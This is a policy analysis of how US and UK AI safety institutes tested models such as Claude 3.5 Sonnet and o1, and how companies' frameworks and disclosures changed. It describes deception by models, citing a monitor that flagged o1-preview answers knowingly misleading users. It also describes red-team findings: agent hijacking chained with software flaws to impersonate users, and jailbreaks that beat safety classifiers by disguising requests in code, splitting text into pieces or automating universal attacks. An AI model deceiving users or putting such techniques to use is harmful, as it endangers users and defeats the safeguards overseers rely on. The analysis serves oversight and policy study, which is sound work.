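This is the firmest finding in either evaluation, because the effect was so large that the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. The institutes described it as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and did not present Sonnet as unusually weak. They also noted that they tested only the safeguards built into the model. Developers can also monitor use and ban accounts, and nobody tested whether Anthropic would have caught the people making these requests.

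The institutes published no safeguard results for o1. The version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so testing its refusals would have revealed little about the public version. But this meant the government could tell the public nothing about how easily someone could misuse o1, which is half of what the institute asked developers to find out in its guidance.

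### A faulty version of o1, and other limits

The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and the published scores reflect those changes. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

The faults may have mattered in a family of tasks where the agent has to use outside tools that may be broken. o1 did worst there compared with the upgraded Sonnet, succeeding 24% of the time against Sonnet's 72%. That family is one of seven in the software engineering average. Without it, o1 would have scored about 54% instead of 50%, and Sonnet would still have been ahead. The faults may have lowered o1's scores elsewhere too.

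Time and money also limited the tests. UK AISI said it did not have enough time to find the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Both institutes used one basic agent design and spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost. A higher message limit would probably not have helped the upgraded Sonnet much on Cybench, since cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point. But o1 was still solving new challenges late in its attempts, so the limit may have lowered its score.

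Later research makes this more of a concern. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose steadily each time a model's computing budget was multiplied, and it found no plateau. UK AISI put the average cost of a run at around $10 even with a very large computing budget. Testing many tasks many times soon becomes expensive, but a criminal interested in one target has to pay only for that target.

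Both institutes warned against reading their results as showing whether a model was safe or fit for release. They had measured certain capabilities, and for Sonnet certain safeguards, at one point in time with methods that were still changing. Estimating the risk would also require threat profiles, which US AISI's guidance asked developers to draw up. For these two models, US AISI left that work to the companies.

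The tests were better suited to the narrower question of marginal risk, meaning how much risk a new model adds. On most of them, the new models offered little beyond what people could already get from existing models. That is reassuring only if the risk from existing models is acceptable, which the institutes did not judge either.

The o1 evaluation also had more outside help than the earlier one. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The cyber specialists read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. The outside experts supplied some of the government expertise that US AISI lacked, but the published report does not include the specialists'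 conclusions.

### How critics read the results

The Center for AI Policy, which was campaigning for Congress to establish the institute in law, was alarmed by the combined findings that Sonnet, when given tools, could match or exceed experts at working with DNA and protein sequences, and that its safeguards were easy to defeat. The group argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall.

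The safeguard finding supports part of this argument, but the biology finding supports much less of it. Sonnet did better than experts on one set of multiple-choice questions and worse on three others, including the set on laboratory procedures, where an attacker would probably need help. The institutes had not tested whether a jailbroken Sonnet could help anyone make a weapon. The comparison with a recall also depends on there being a standard for the model to fail, and no government body had set one. The lack of a standard may be a better argument for the group's proposal.

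The dispute over o1 was about whether the testers had seen the right model. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argued that OpenAI had run many of its safety tests on an earlier, weaker version than the one it released, and complained that its system card did not disclose this. He cited posts by an OpenAI employee known as Roon. He hoped that both governments had tested the final version, and said it would be "very bad" if they had not. Days later the institutes confirmed that they had tested a version with faults and without all of its protections. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) had referred only to "a version of the o1 model" and left out the government's results.

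His more general objection was that evaluations like these find a lower bound on what a model can do, while a decision to release it requires an upper bound. He cited the evaluation organisation METR, which had also tested o1 and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. METR used different tasks and a different agent, so the figure can't be applied directly to the government's results, but it shows that the problem could be large. The institutes had fixed what they could and run the tests twice, but they couldn't tell how much ability they had missed.

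Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, largely accepted this point. He told TIME that the science was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks". He thought greater confidence would take far more resources. He also thought only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments, at least with the access his institute then had.

TIME also questioned whether testing made any model safer. UK AISI often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. NIST's summaries of these two evaluations don't mention any changes Anthropic or OpenAI made in response. As far as outsiders could tell, both models came out on schedule, and the initial findings may have reached the developers too late to affect much. The findings may also have led to changes nobody announced.

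### How far later models have gone

The 2024 scores are now far out of date. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge the company gave it, on every attempt, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative about its leading models. Part of any later rise in scores may come from agents finding solutions online, but the cases NIST found are far too few to explain the improvement. When it reviewed records of agents attempting the 40 challenges, it found three cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5, one involving OpenAI's o3, and none involving the versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

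In 2025, a model completed expert-level cyber tasks in UK AISI's tests for the first time, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then, models had also exceeded UK AISI's PhD-level baselines in biology and chemistry, by up to 60% on open-ended questions. Safeguards had improved more unevenly. The expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for certain kinds of request, but UK AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

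The testers have had to build harder tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that by 2026 UK AISI's collection of short cyber tasks had grown from 47 to 95, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. One of these simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which requires a model to combine many of the skills that the 2024 challenges tested separately. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that other organisations were also moving away from isolated, staged challenges because these no longer showed how leading models behave in realistic conditions.

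## Did the guidance and the testing change how developers evaluate and protect their models?

The testing led to changes at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, government testers found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards, and the companies described repairs they had made as a result. There is much less evidence that the guidance changed anything at either company. Their 2023 safety frameworks already included most of its main ideas, and when they revised those frameworks they credited other sources.

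### What the institute took from the companies

The U.S. AI Safety Institute cited company safety frameworks in its advice on documenting threat profiles, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. In its advice on monitoring misuse, it cited safety policies from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others, some of which the companies had prepared for the 2023 summit in Britain.

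So the companies had some influence on the government's guidance, which may help developers that have no framework of their own. Good evidence that the institute influenced OpenAI and Anthropic would be a case where it asked for more than they were doing and they then did it.

### The frameworks before and after the guidance

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to rating its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. A model would rate medium for weapons if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat, and high if it gave the same help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place,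 and would develop it further only if it rated high or lower.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

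Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their frameworks since the first draft of the guidance. Anthropic published a new version in October 2024 and rewrote it in February 2026. OpenAI published its second version in April 2025.

| Practice in the guidance | Already there in 2023 | What the companies changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles | OpenAI described whom a model could help, and to do what | OpenAI wrote threat models for three areas; Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
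| Thresholds | Both companies had them | Both tied them to required safeguards; in 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to meet the strictest standards alone |
| Testing with safeguards removed | OpenAI planned to test models without safeguards, and versions trained for misuse | Anthropic undertook to match the effort of likely attackers when testing capabilities |
| Independent red teams | OpenAI planned audits by third parties | Anthropic added outside expert advice in 2024 and outside reviewers in 2026 |
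| Margin of safety | Anthropic had a numerical buffer | Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates |

### Changes that fit the guidance

In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers in the second draft of its guidance to match dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did this with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

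OpenAI most likely followed Anthropic rather than the guidance, although the guidance appears to have worked if one looks only at those dates. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic had already reorganised its policy around "Capability Thresholds" and "Required Safeguards" in October 2024. OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. The institute may have followed Anthropic too, although commenters had also urged it to use capability thresholds.

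Anthropic's change to how hard its testers should try matches the guidance more closely. In July 2024 the institute asked developers to allow for any gap between their own efforts to get the best out of a model and an attacker's. Anthropic's earlier policy had fixed its testing effort at 1% of computing. In October the company dropped that figure and committed to matching the effort it expected from potential adversaries.

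The timing is consistent with NIST's guidance having influenced Anthropic, but the company had its own reasons for the change. It explained that specific methods go out of date as research advances. After reviewing its first year under the old policy, it also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing before it answers or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic had found this problem itself, so it did not need NIST to point it out.

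The institute's first draft asked for a roadmap with goals and dates for security and safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic began publishing a similar one. Its goals are public targets rather than firm commitments, and the company grades its own progress. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals, including one to launch a set of ambitious research projects.

The other addition is outside review, which resembles the independent scrutiny that the institute dropped from its second draft. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, outside reviewers read the company's risk assessments with few or no redactions and publish their criticisms. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and they can write what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

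The policy requires this only in limited circumstances, mainly when a model can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. These reviewers also judge the company's reasoning and do not attack the model as a red team would. Still, Anthropic has gone further here than NIST's current draft recommends. It did so more than a year after the institute dropped the idea, so the guidance probably wasn't the cause.

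### Changes that went the other way

Anthropic moved away from the guidance on margins of safety. Its 2023 policy included a "6x" buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold, measured by how much further the company could scale up its models before reaching the threshold. Less than three months after the first draft of the guidance came out, Anthropic dropped the number and promised only informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

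Anthropic argued that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be, which is close to what the institute had said about measurement in general. Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one area had never been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, so the buffer there had been mainly a written commitment. This is a reason for caution about all of these comparisons, because a framework is much weaker evidence of what a company's staff do than of what the company has promised.

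The change to Anthropic's promise to pause is more important. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the 2026 version, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide standards unilaterally. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short.

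Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument has some force, since one company's pause does little to reduce the danger from another company's model. But it also gives every developer a reason to keep going as long as the others do. The institute's guidance on halting development or delaying release did not depend on what competitors were doing. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, which is a much weaker assurance than a promise to do so.

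Anthropic made a smaller retreat on security. The institute had recommended protection against employees who might steal a model or help a thief, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its more dangerous models. It considered theft by the few employees capable of it a minor part of the risk, because a jailbreak was more likely to give many people access to a model without safeguards.

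Both companies' frameworks also cover less than the guidance does. OpenAI limits its framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $600 million of harm a year that criminal groups caused in the earlier worked example would fall far below that threshold, as would the harm from most sexual abuse imagery.

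In 2025 OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the areas it tracks and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic have other policies for lesser harms outside their frameworks.

The companies were stricter than the second draft about the baseline for marginal risk. The institute's baseline includes existing AI models, so it shifts with each new release, while the companies' baselines stay fixed even if a competitor releases something dangerous. OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best models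 of 2023.

The companies still consider marginal risk, however. OpenAI deals with it separately, in its rules on safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members, must approve the assessment.

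### Whom the companies credited

Neither company credited the misuse guidance when explaining these changes. Anthropic wrote that methods for building safety cases had inspired its 2024 revision, and it attributed most of the other changes to its own experience. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it again cited what it had learned from more than two years of using the policy. Its July 2026 policy, which includes a history of every version, does not mention NIST.

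Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, connects the company's work on risk assessment to a G7 code of conduct and to commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The page does mention working with NIST, but on the more general AI Risk Management Framework.

OpenAI (2025) announced in February 2025 that it was revising its framework in response to real-world testing, expert feedback and new research. In the finished version, it credited Anthropic for the parallel with Anthropic's reports and Meta for helping to inform the criteria for choosing which risks to track. It also listed "the U.S. government and its partners" among those whose feedback it uses where appropriate. That phrase could include the institute, but it could equally mean the agencies that deal with weapons or cyberattacks.

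The guidance could have influenced these frameworks without being credited. Companies have little reason to cite an unfinished draft, and institute staff could have passed on the same ideas in conversation. But OpenAI credited two competitors, and both companies later praised the government's testers by name. If the guidance had shaped the frameworks in an important way, the companies would probably have mentioned it at least in passing.

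### What the testers found in 2025, and what the companies repaired

The evidence that testing mattered is much more direct. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with UK AISI and CAISI, the renamed US AISI.

CAISI's clearest contribution was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. Its team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find two new software flaws. At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use.

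The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow malicious instructions instead of its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

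The flaw was serious and was fixed quickly, but CAISI found it in a product that people were already using. The user would have been the victim, so the flaw had more to do with ordinary computer security than with the guidance's main concern, which is a user who asks a model for dangerous help.

UK AISI's work for OpenAI was closer to the guidance. From May 2025 it tested the company's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous content, and others led it to change the product or how it enforced its rules. Several weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out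 without triggering the filters. Testing the model alone would probably have missed these.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens requests and answers to stop jailbreaks. The institutes tested it on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness they found. Testers misled the classifiers with false information, disguised harmful requests in code, and broke dangerous text into pieces that looked harmless. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

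Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised text. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but perhaps not others like it. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using the automated system's jailbreak to make improvements.

The institutes found faults in a system that Anthropic was already building, but they did not give the company the idea of using classifiers. By October 2024 Anthropic had published plans for four layers of protection: controls on who gets access, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

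### From single tests to repeated ones

The 2024 evaluations were one-time tests, mostly of what the models could do. By 2025, much of the work had become a cycle in which the testers attacked a prototype, the company strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again.

Repeated testing matters because a safeguard has to work against people who adapt to it. A single test may reveal one successful attack, but only repeated tests can show whether the fix works and whether a small variation on the attack would get through. The testers also learn how the system works, which helps them find weaknesses that depend on several parts of it. OpenAI concluded that continuing work could go deeper and be more valuable than a single evaluation before release.

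Both companies also thought that access had made the testing more effective. They gave testers:

- prototypes of safeguards before release;
- versions of their models with some or all protections removed;
- internal documents, such as detailed rules on which requests the safeguards should block;
- information from inside the safeguards. Anthropic showed testers the scores its classifiers gave to each attempt, and OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

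Testers who can see the scores, for example, learn whether their latest change brought an attack closer to success, so they can improve it much faster than an ordinary attacker, who learns only whether an attempt has failed. OpenAI also saved UK AISI time by turning off the system that would normally have banned its accounts.

As part of the testing, OpenAI's staff also met UK AISI about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open at critical times. Anthropic found that the government testers complemented its public bounty programmes. Those programmes bring in many reports from a wide range of people, but a specialist team has the time and knowledge to find subtler faults.

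This approach follows the institute's advice on red teams fairly closely, including its suggestion of extra access. In its second draft, the institute also suggested testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product, and the companies' testers did all three. The institute's staff were now carrying out its own advice, so the guidance may have had some influence through the tests even if nobody at the companies consulted it.

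Testers with such inside access can find faults that a criminal would probably never discover, as OpenAI pointed out, so a long list of weaknesses may exaggerate the danger to the public. Testers who have spent months helping to improve a safeguard are also no longer quite the detached examiners envisaged in the first draft. There is no sign that this biased the results, but it is a reason to have a separate team make any final judgment about whether a system is safe enough.

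### How much the companies' accounts can prove

All of these accounts come from organisations that took part. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* said the work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. It confirmed that both companies had provided in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but gave no results of its own.

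There is strong evidence that the weaknesses existed and that the companies repaired many of them. The companies admitted to specific and sometimes embarrassing faults, and they had little reason to invent one that let attackers impersonate customers. Both institutes also publicly endorsed the accounts. Still, everyone involved had a reason to present the work as a success. The companies could show that they took security seriously, and CAISI, which had received a new name and a more industry-friendly mission only three months earlier, could show that it was useful to American firms.

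It is less clear how much safer the products became. Neither company published the success rate of the same attacks before and after its repairs. The closest substitute is UK AISI's view, as OpenAI reported it, that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. With its monitoring, OpenAI would then probably have identified and banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

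OpenAI's 2026 *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* again credited the two institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its newest classifiers, which also examine the model's internal activity. The government testers deserve only part of the credit for this progress. OpenAI, for example, also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards.

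Even less of the credit belongs to the American agreements, because UK AISI did the work on OpenAI's biological safeguards under its own arrangement with the company. CAISI clearly deserves credit for the ChatGPT Agent repair. Anthropic linked its tests to its agreements with both institutes but did not say which institute found which weakness.

Repeated testing also continues only as long as the company agrees to it. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI until after its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could still find problems after that, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

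## Did they change what developers disclose?

The guidance and the agreements seem to have changed disclosure less than they changed testing. Developers were already publishing system cards in 2023. The agreements led to two detailed government reports on American models in late 2024, but the government kept most of its later findings about American models private. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

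### How the o1 system card compares with the guidance

In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to publish their evaluation methods and results, safeguards, relevant training data and internal decision-making, and to report incidents of misuse. Some of this was established practice. The institute cited OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 system card, Anthropic's 2024 addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities as examples of sharing evaluations. It supported its advice to update reports with each major version by citing voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House in September 2023.

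An improvement where disclosure had been weak would be a better sign of the guidance's influence than another card in the same style. One such weakness, which Stanford HAI had noted in its comments on the draft, was that outsiders could not reproduce most developers' evaluations of intentional harm.

OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, published on December 5, 2024, four months after the first draft, reports results well. It gives o1's scores beside those of OpenAI's older models, even when o1 did worse. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 93% for o1-preview. In another test, OpenAI told the models never to output a certain phrase, then tried to trick them into saying it through the instructions that an app's developer can add. o1 resisted 70% of the time and GPT-4o 82%.

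The card describes methods less well. An outsider could repeat some of the tests, because OpenAI used public collections of prompts and explained how it chose from them. For example, from one collection of real conversations, it took the 200 conversations in each category that its moderation software rated most harmful. But OpenAI wrote its two main sets of harmful requests itself, and it described the software that graded the answers only as an "autograder".

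To test for deception, OpenAI had GPT-4o read about 100,000 answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and flag any that knowingly misled the user. GPT-4o flagged 0.17%. OpenAI reported this as a result for o1, although it had just explained that the answers came from o1-preview. This supports thezvi's complaint that much of the o1 system card was not about the model OpenAI released.

OpenAI also reported that this monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of examples, but not how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed deception. The monitor flagged 180 of the 100,000 answers, but would have flagged around 8,000 if it had raised false alarms on 8% of honest ones. Most of its errors on the small set may therefore have been misses, or that set may have been very different from the larger one. Either way, a reader can't work out how much deception the monitor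 missed.

OpenAI described its safeguards, which included training o1 to refuse harmful requests, using separate moderation models for the worst content, and teaching o1 to prioritize instructions from OpenAI first, then app developers, then users. It gave test scores for each level of this hierarchy. This roughly matched the institute's request for an account of how safeguards work in each channel through which people reach the model.

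OpenAI gave much less detail about its training data. It named three broad sources: public data, data from commercial partners and datasets it had made itself. It said it filtered out personal information and "harmful or sensitive content", such as sexual abuse material. The institute had asked for data sources and filtering criteria relevant to misuse. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether "harmful" content included dangerous laboratory methods, which would matter to a reader worried about biological weapons.

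A system card is a poor place to look for the other two items on the list. OpenAI had already set out its rules for release in its Preparedness Framework, so the card mainly had to report the evaluations those rules required. A card published on launch day also can't report misuse that happens later, which the institute had wanted developers to share with incident databases.

Disclosure of evaluation methods was still weak in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that public information about leading AI systems rarely included the precise conditions of an evaluation, and that readers usually couldn't tell whether a company had softened or withheld negative findings. The paper has authors from 28 organisations and affiliations, including several that test AI models and could gain work from more auditing. But its description fits the o1 card, and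 it suggests that the guidance had not solved the problem it was most specific about.

### Government testing in three system cards

OpenAI devoted one sentence of the o1 system card to the tests by US AISI and UK AISI, noting that these were "not included in this report". The card did include results from OpenAI's own external red-teaming campaign.

OpenAI had received initial findings before the release and could have told readers whether it had changed anything because of them, even if it was leaving the findings for the institutes to publish. The institutes published them 13 days later.

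By 2026 some cards contained much more. In July 2026 or shortly before, OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published one covering two models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, both cards list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

| System card | Mentions government testing? | Gives findings? | Credits a change to the testers? |
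|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 (December 2024) | Yes, by US AISI and UK AISI | No | Not where it mentions the tests |
| Anthropic, Mythos and Fable (2026) | Yes, by UK AISI | Vulnerabilities from UK AISI; none from CAISI | Transformer reports none |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (2026) | Yes, by UK AISI | Vulnerabilities from UK AISI; none from CAISI | Transformer reports none |

Three cards are too few to show a trend. Transformer counted only vulnerabilities, so either 2026 card might contain other results from CAISI. The difference between the two governments is still striking, because the American agreements were supposed to cover this kind of work.

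The omission is even more striking for GPT-5.6 because the US government had intervened in its release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on July 9. The public knew the government had been worried enough to ask for a delay, but the model's card did not describe any weakness found by the government's own testing centre.

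CAISI may have found no vulnerabilities in these models, or found some that nobody was willing to publish. It may also have concentrated on what the models could do rather than on how to break their safeguards, and it had far fewer staff than UK AISI.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their fullest accounts of CAISI's work in September 2025 posts describing weaknesses and repairs, rather than in system cards. The posts were more candid than the o1 card and are the best evidence that the agreements increased disclosure. But the companies chose what to include, and published the posts after the products were in use.

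### More than 40 evaluations, and what the public saw of them

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading unreleased models. The figure appears to cover tests both before and after release, but NIST did not give separate counts or name the models. The number of models tested may be smaller, because CAISI sometimes tested several versions of the same system.

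The institute and its successor have published full evaluations of at least these models:

| Model | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | Published November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI (US) | Published December 2024 |
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek (China) | Published September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | Tested November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Published May 2026 |
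| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Dated July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Published July 2026 |

The first five reports predate NIST's announcement. If all five are among the 40 evaluations, the public had seen reports on about one in eight. If the 40 include only work under the agreements with American companies, the public had seen reports on closer to one in 20. Both reports on American models date from the Biden administration, and all five since then have been about Chinese models.

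One practical reason for the difference is that most of the Chinese models have open weights, so CAISI can download them, run them on its own servers and publish the results without asking anyone. It usually needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and the company may have negotiated a say over publication.

CAISI also had a political reason to publish evaluations of Chinese models rather than reports on weaknesses in American ones. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models as appropriate. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the NIST announcement that the report showed "American AI dominates". Later reports also compared the two countries. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, and in the later evaluation of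 DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST estimated that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models include some information about American models, because CAISI used them for comparison. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Models earn credit for each stage they reach. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do.

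The American government has published the hacking scores of leading American models with some of their protections removed, but it did so in the appendix to a report about a Chinese competitor, and it did not say whether the American scores were dangerous. It is also not always easy to tell which model a score belongs to. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. It does not name those American models, or the four models that had previously completed the whole attack.

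### The pause in publication

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Republican senator Budd (2026). A developer might therefore not learn what the government had found about its own model.

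The pause was partial, or did not apply equally to everyone. The report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is dated July 8 but contains a market value from July 17, so CAISI was still working on it more than a month after the pause began. The assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, followed on July 23.

Even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models had become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick in August why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. The published reports partly support this claim. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered censorship, while the GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. Khanna also asked why the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing its model assessments and why CAISI had removed information about its testing agreements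 from its website.

By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Whitford (2026) reported in July, in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, that both technology companies and policy groups were concerned about the government's lack of transparency.

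### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy is justified. A report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the problem, and perhaps afterwards if other models share it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute allowed for this in the first draft of its guidance. Some later tests took place in classified settings, and a public account of them could reveal what the government knows about weapons or about its opponents' methods.

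Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. CAISI has tested some models before their release, and announcing the results could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, agree that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential. They also point out that the public often lacks the expertise to interpret those details.

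The argument from candour is harder to judge. Companies test with the government voluntarily, and by 2026 they often supplied models with reduced safeguards. A company that expected every failure to be publicised might supply less or stop cooperating. This fear is reasonable, but some evidence counts against it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe the government testers' findings in September 2025, and UK AISI's findings appeared in their system cards in 2026. They can evidently tolerate publicity about weaknesses, at least when they control the wording and have had time to fix the problems.

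### The case against it

Without publication, outsiders cannot check a company's account of its own model or the government's account of its own work. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how useful such a check can be. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on a private benchmark, which the model could not have seen in training, and found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

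Nobody outside the government can make the same comparison between CAISI's findings and the safety claims in an OpenAI or Anthropic system card. The companies' claims may well be accurate, but customers currently have a better independent check on a Chinese model than on the American models most of them use.

Publication also lets people check the testers' work, which they couldn't do if the scores were classified. CAISI explained in the GLM-5.2 report that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer recommended, and it printed the prompt. This is the kind of detail Stanford HAI wanted from companies. Readers can also see that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in that report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, and can ask why the scores differ.

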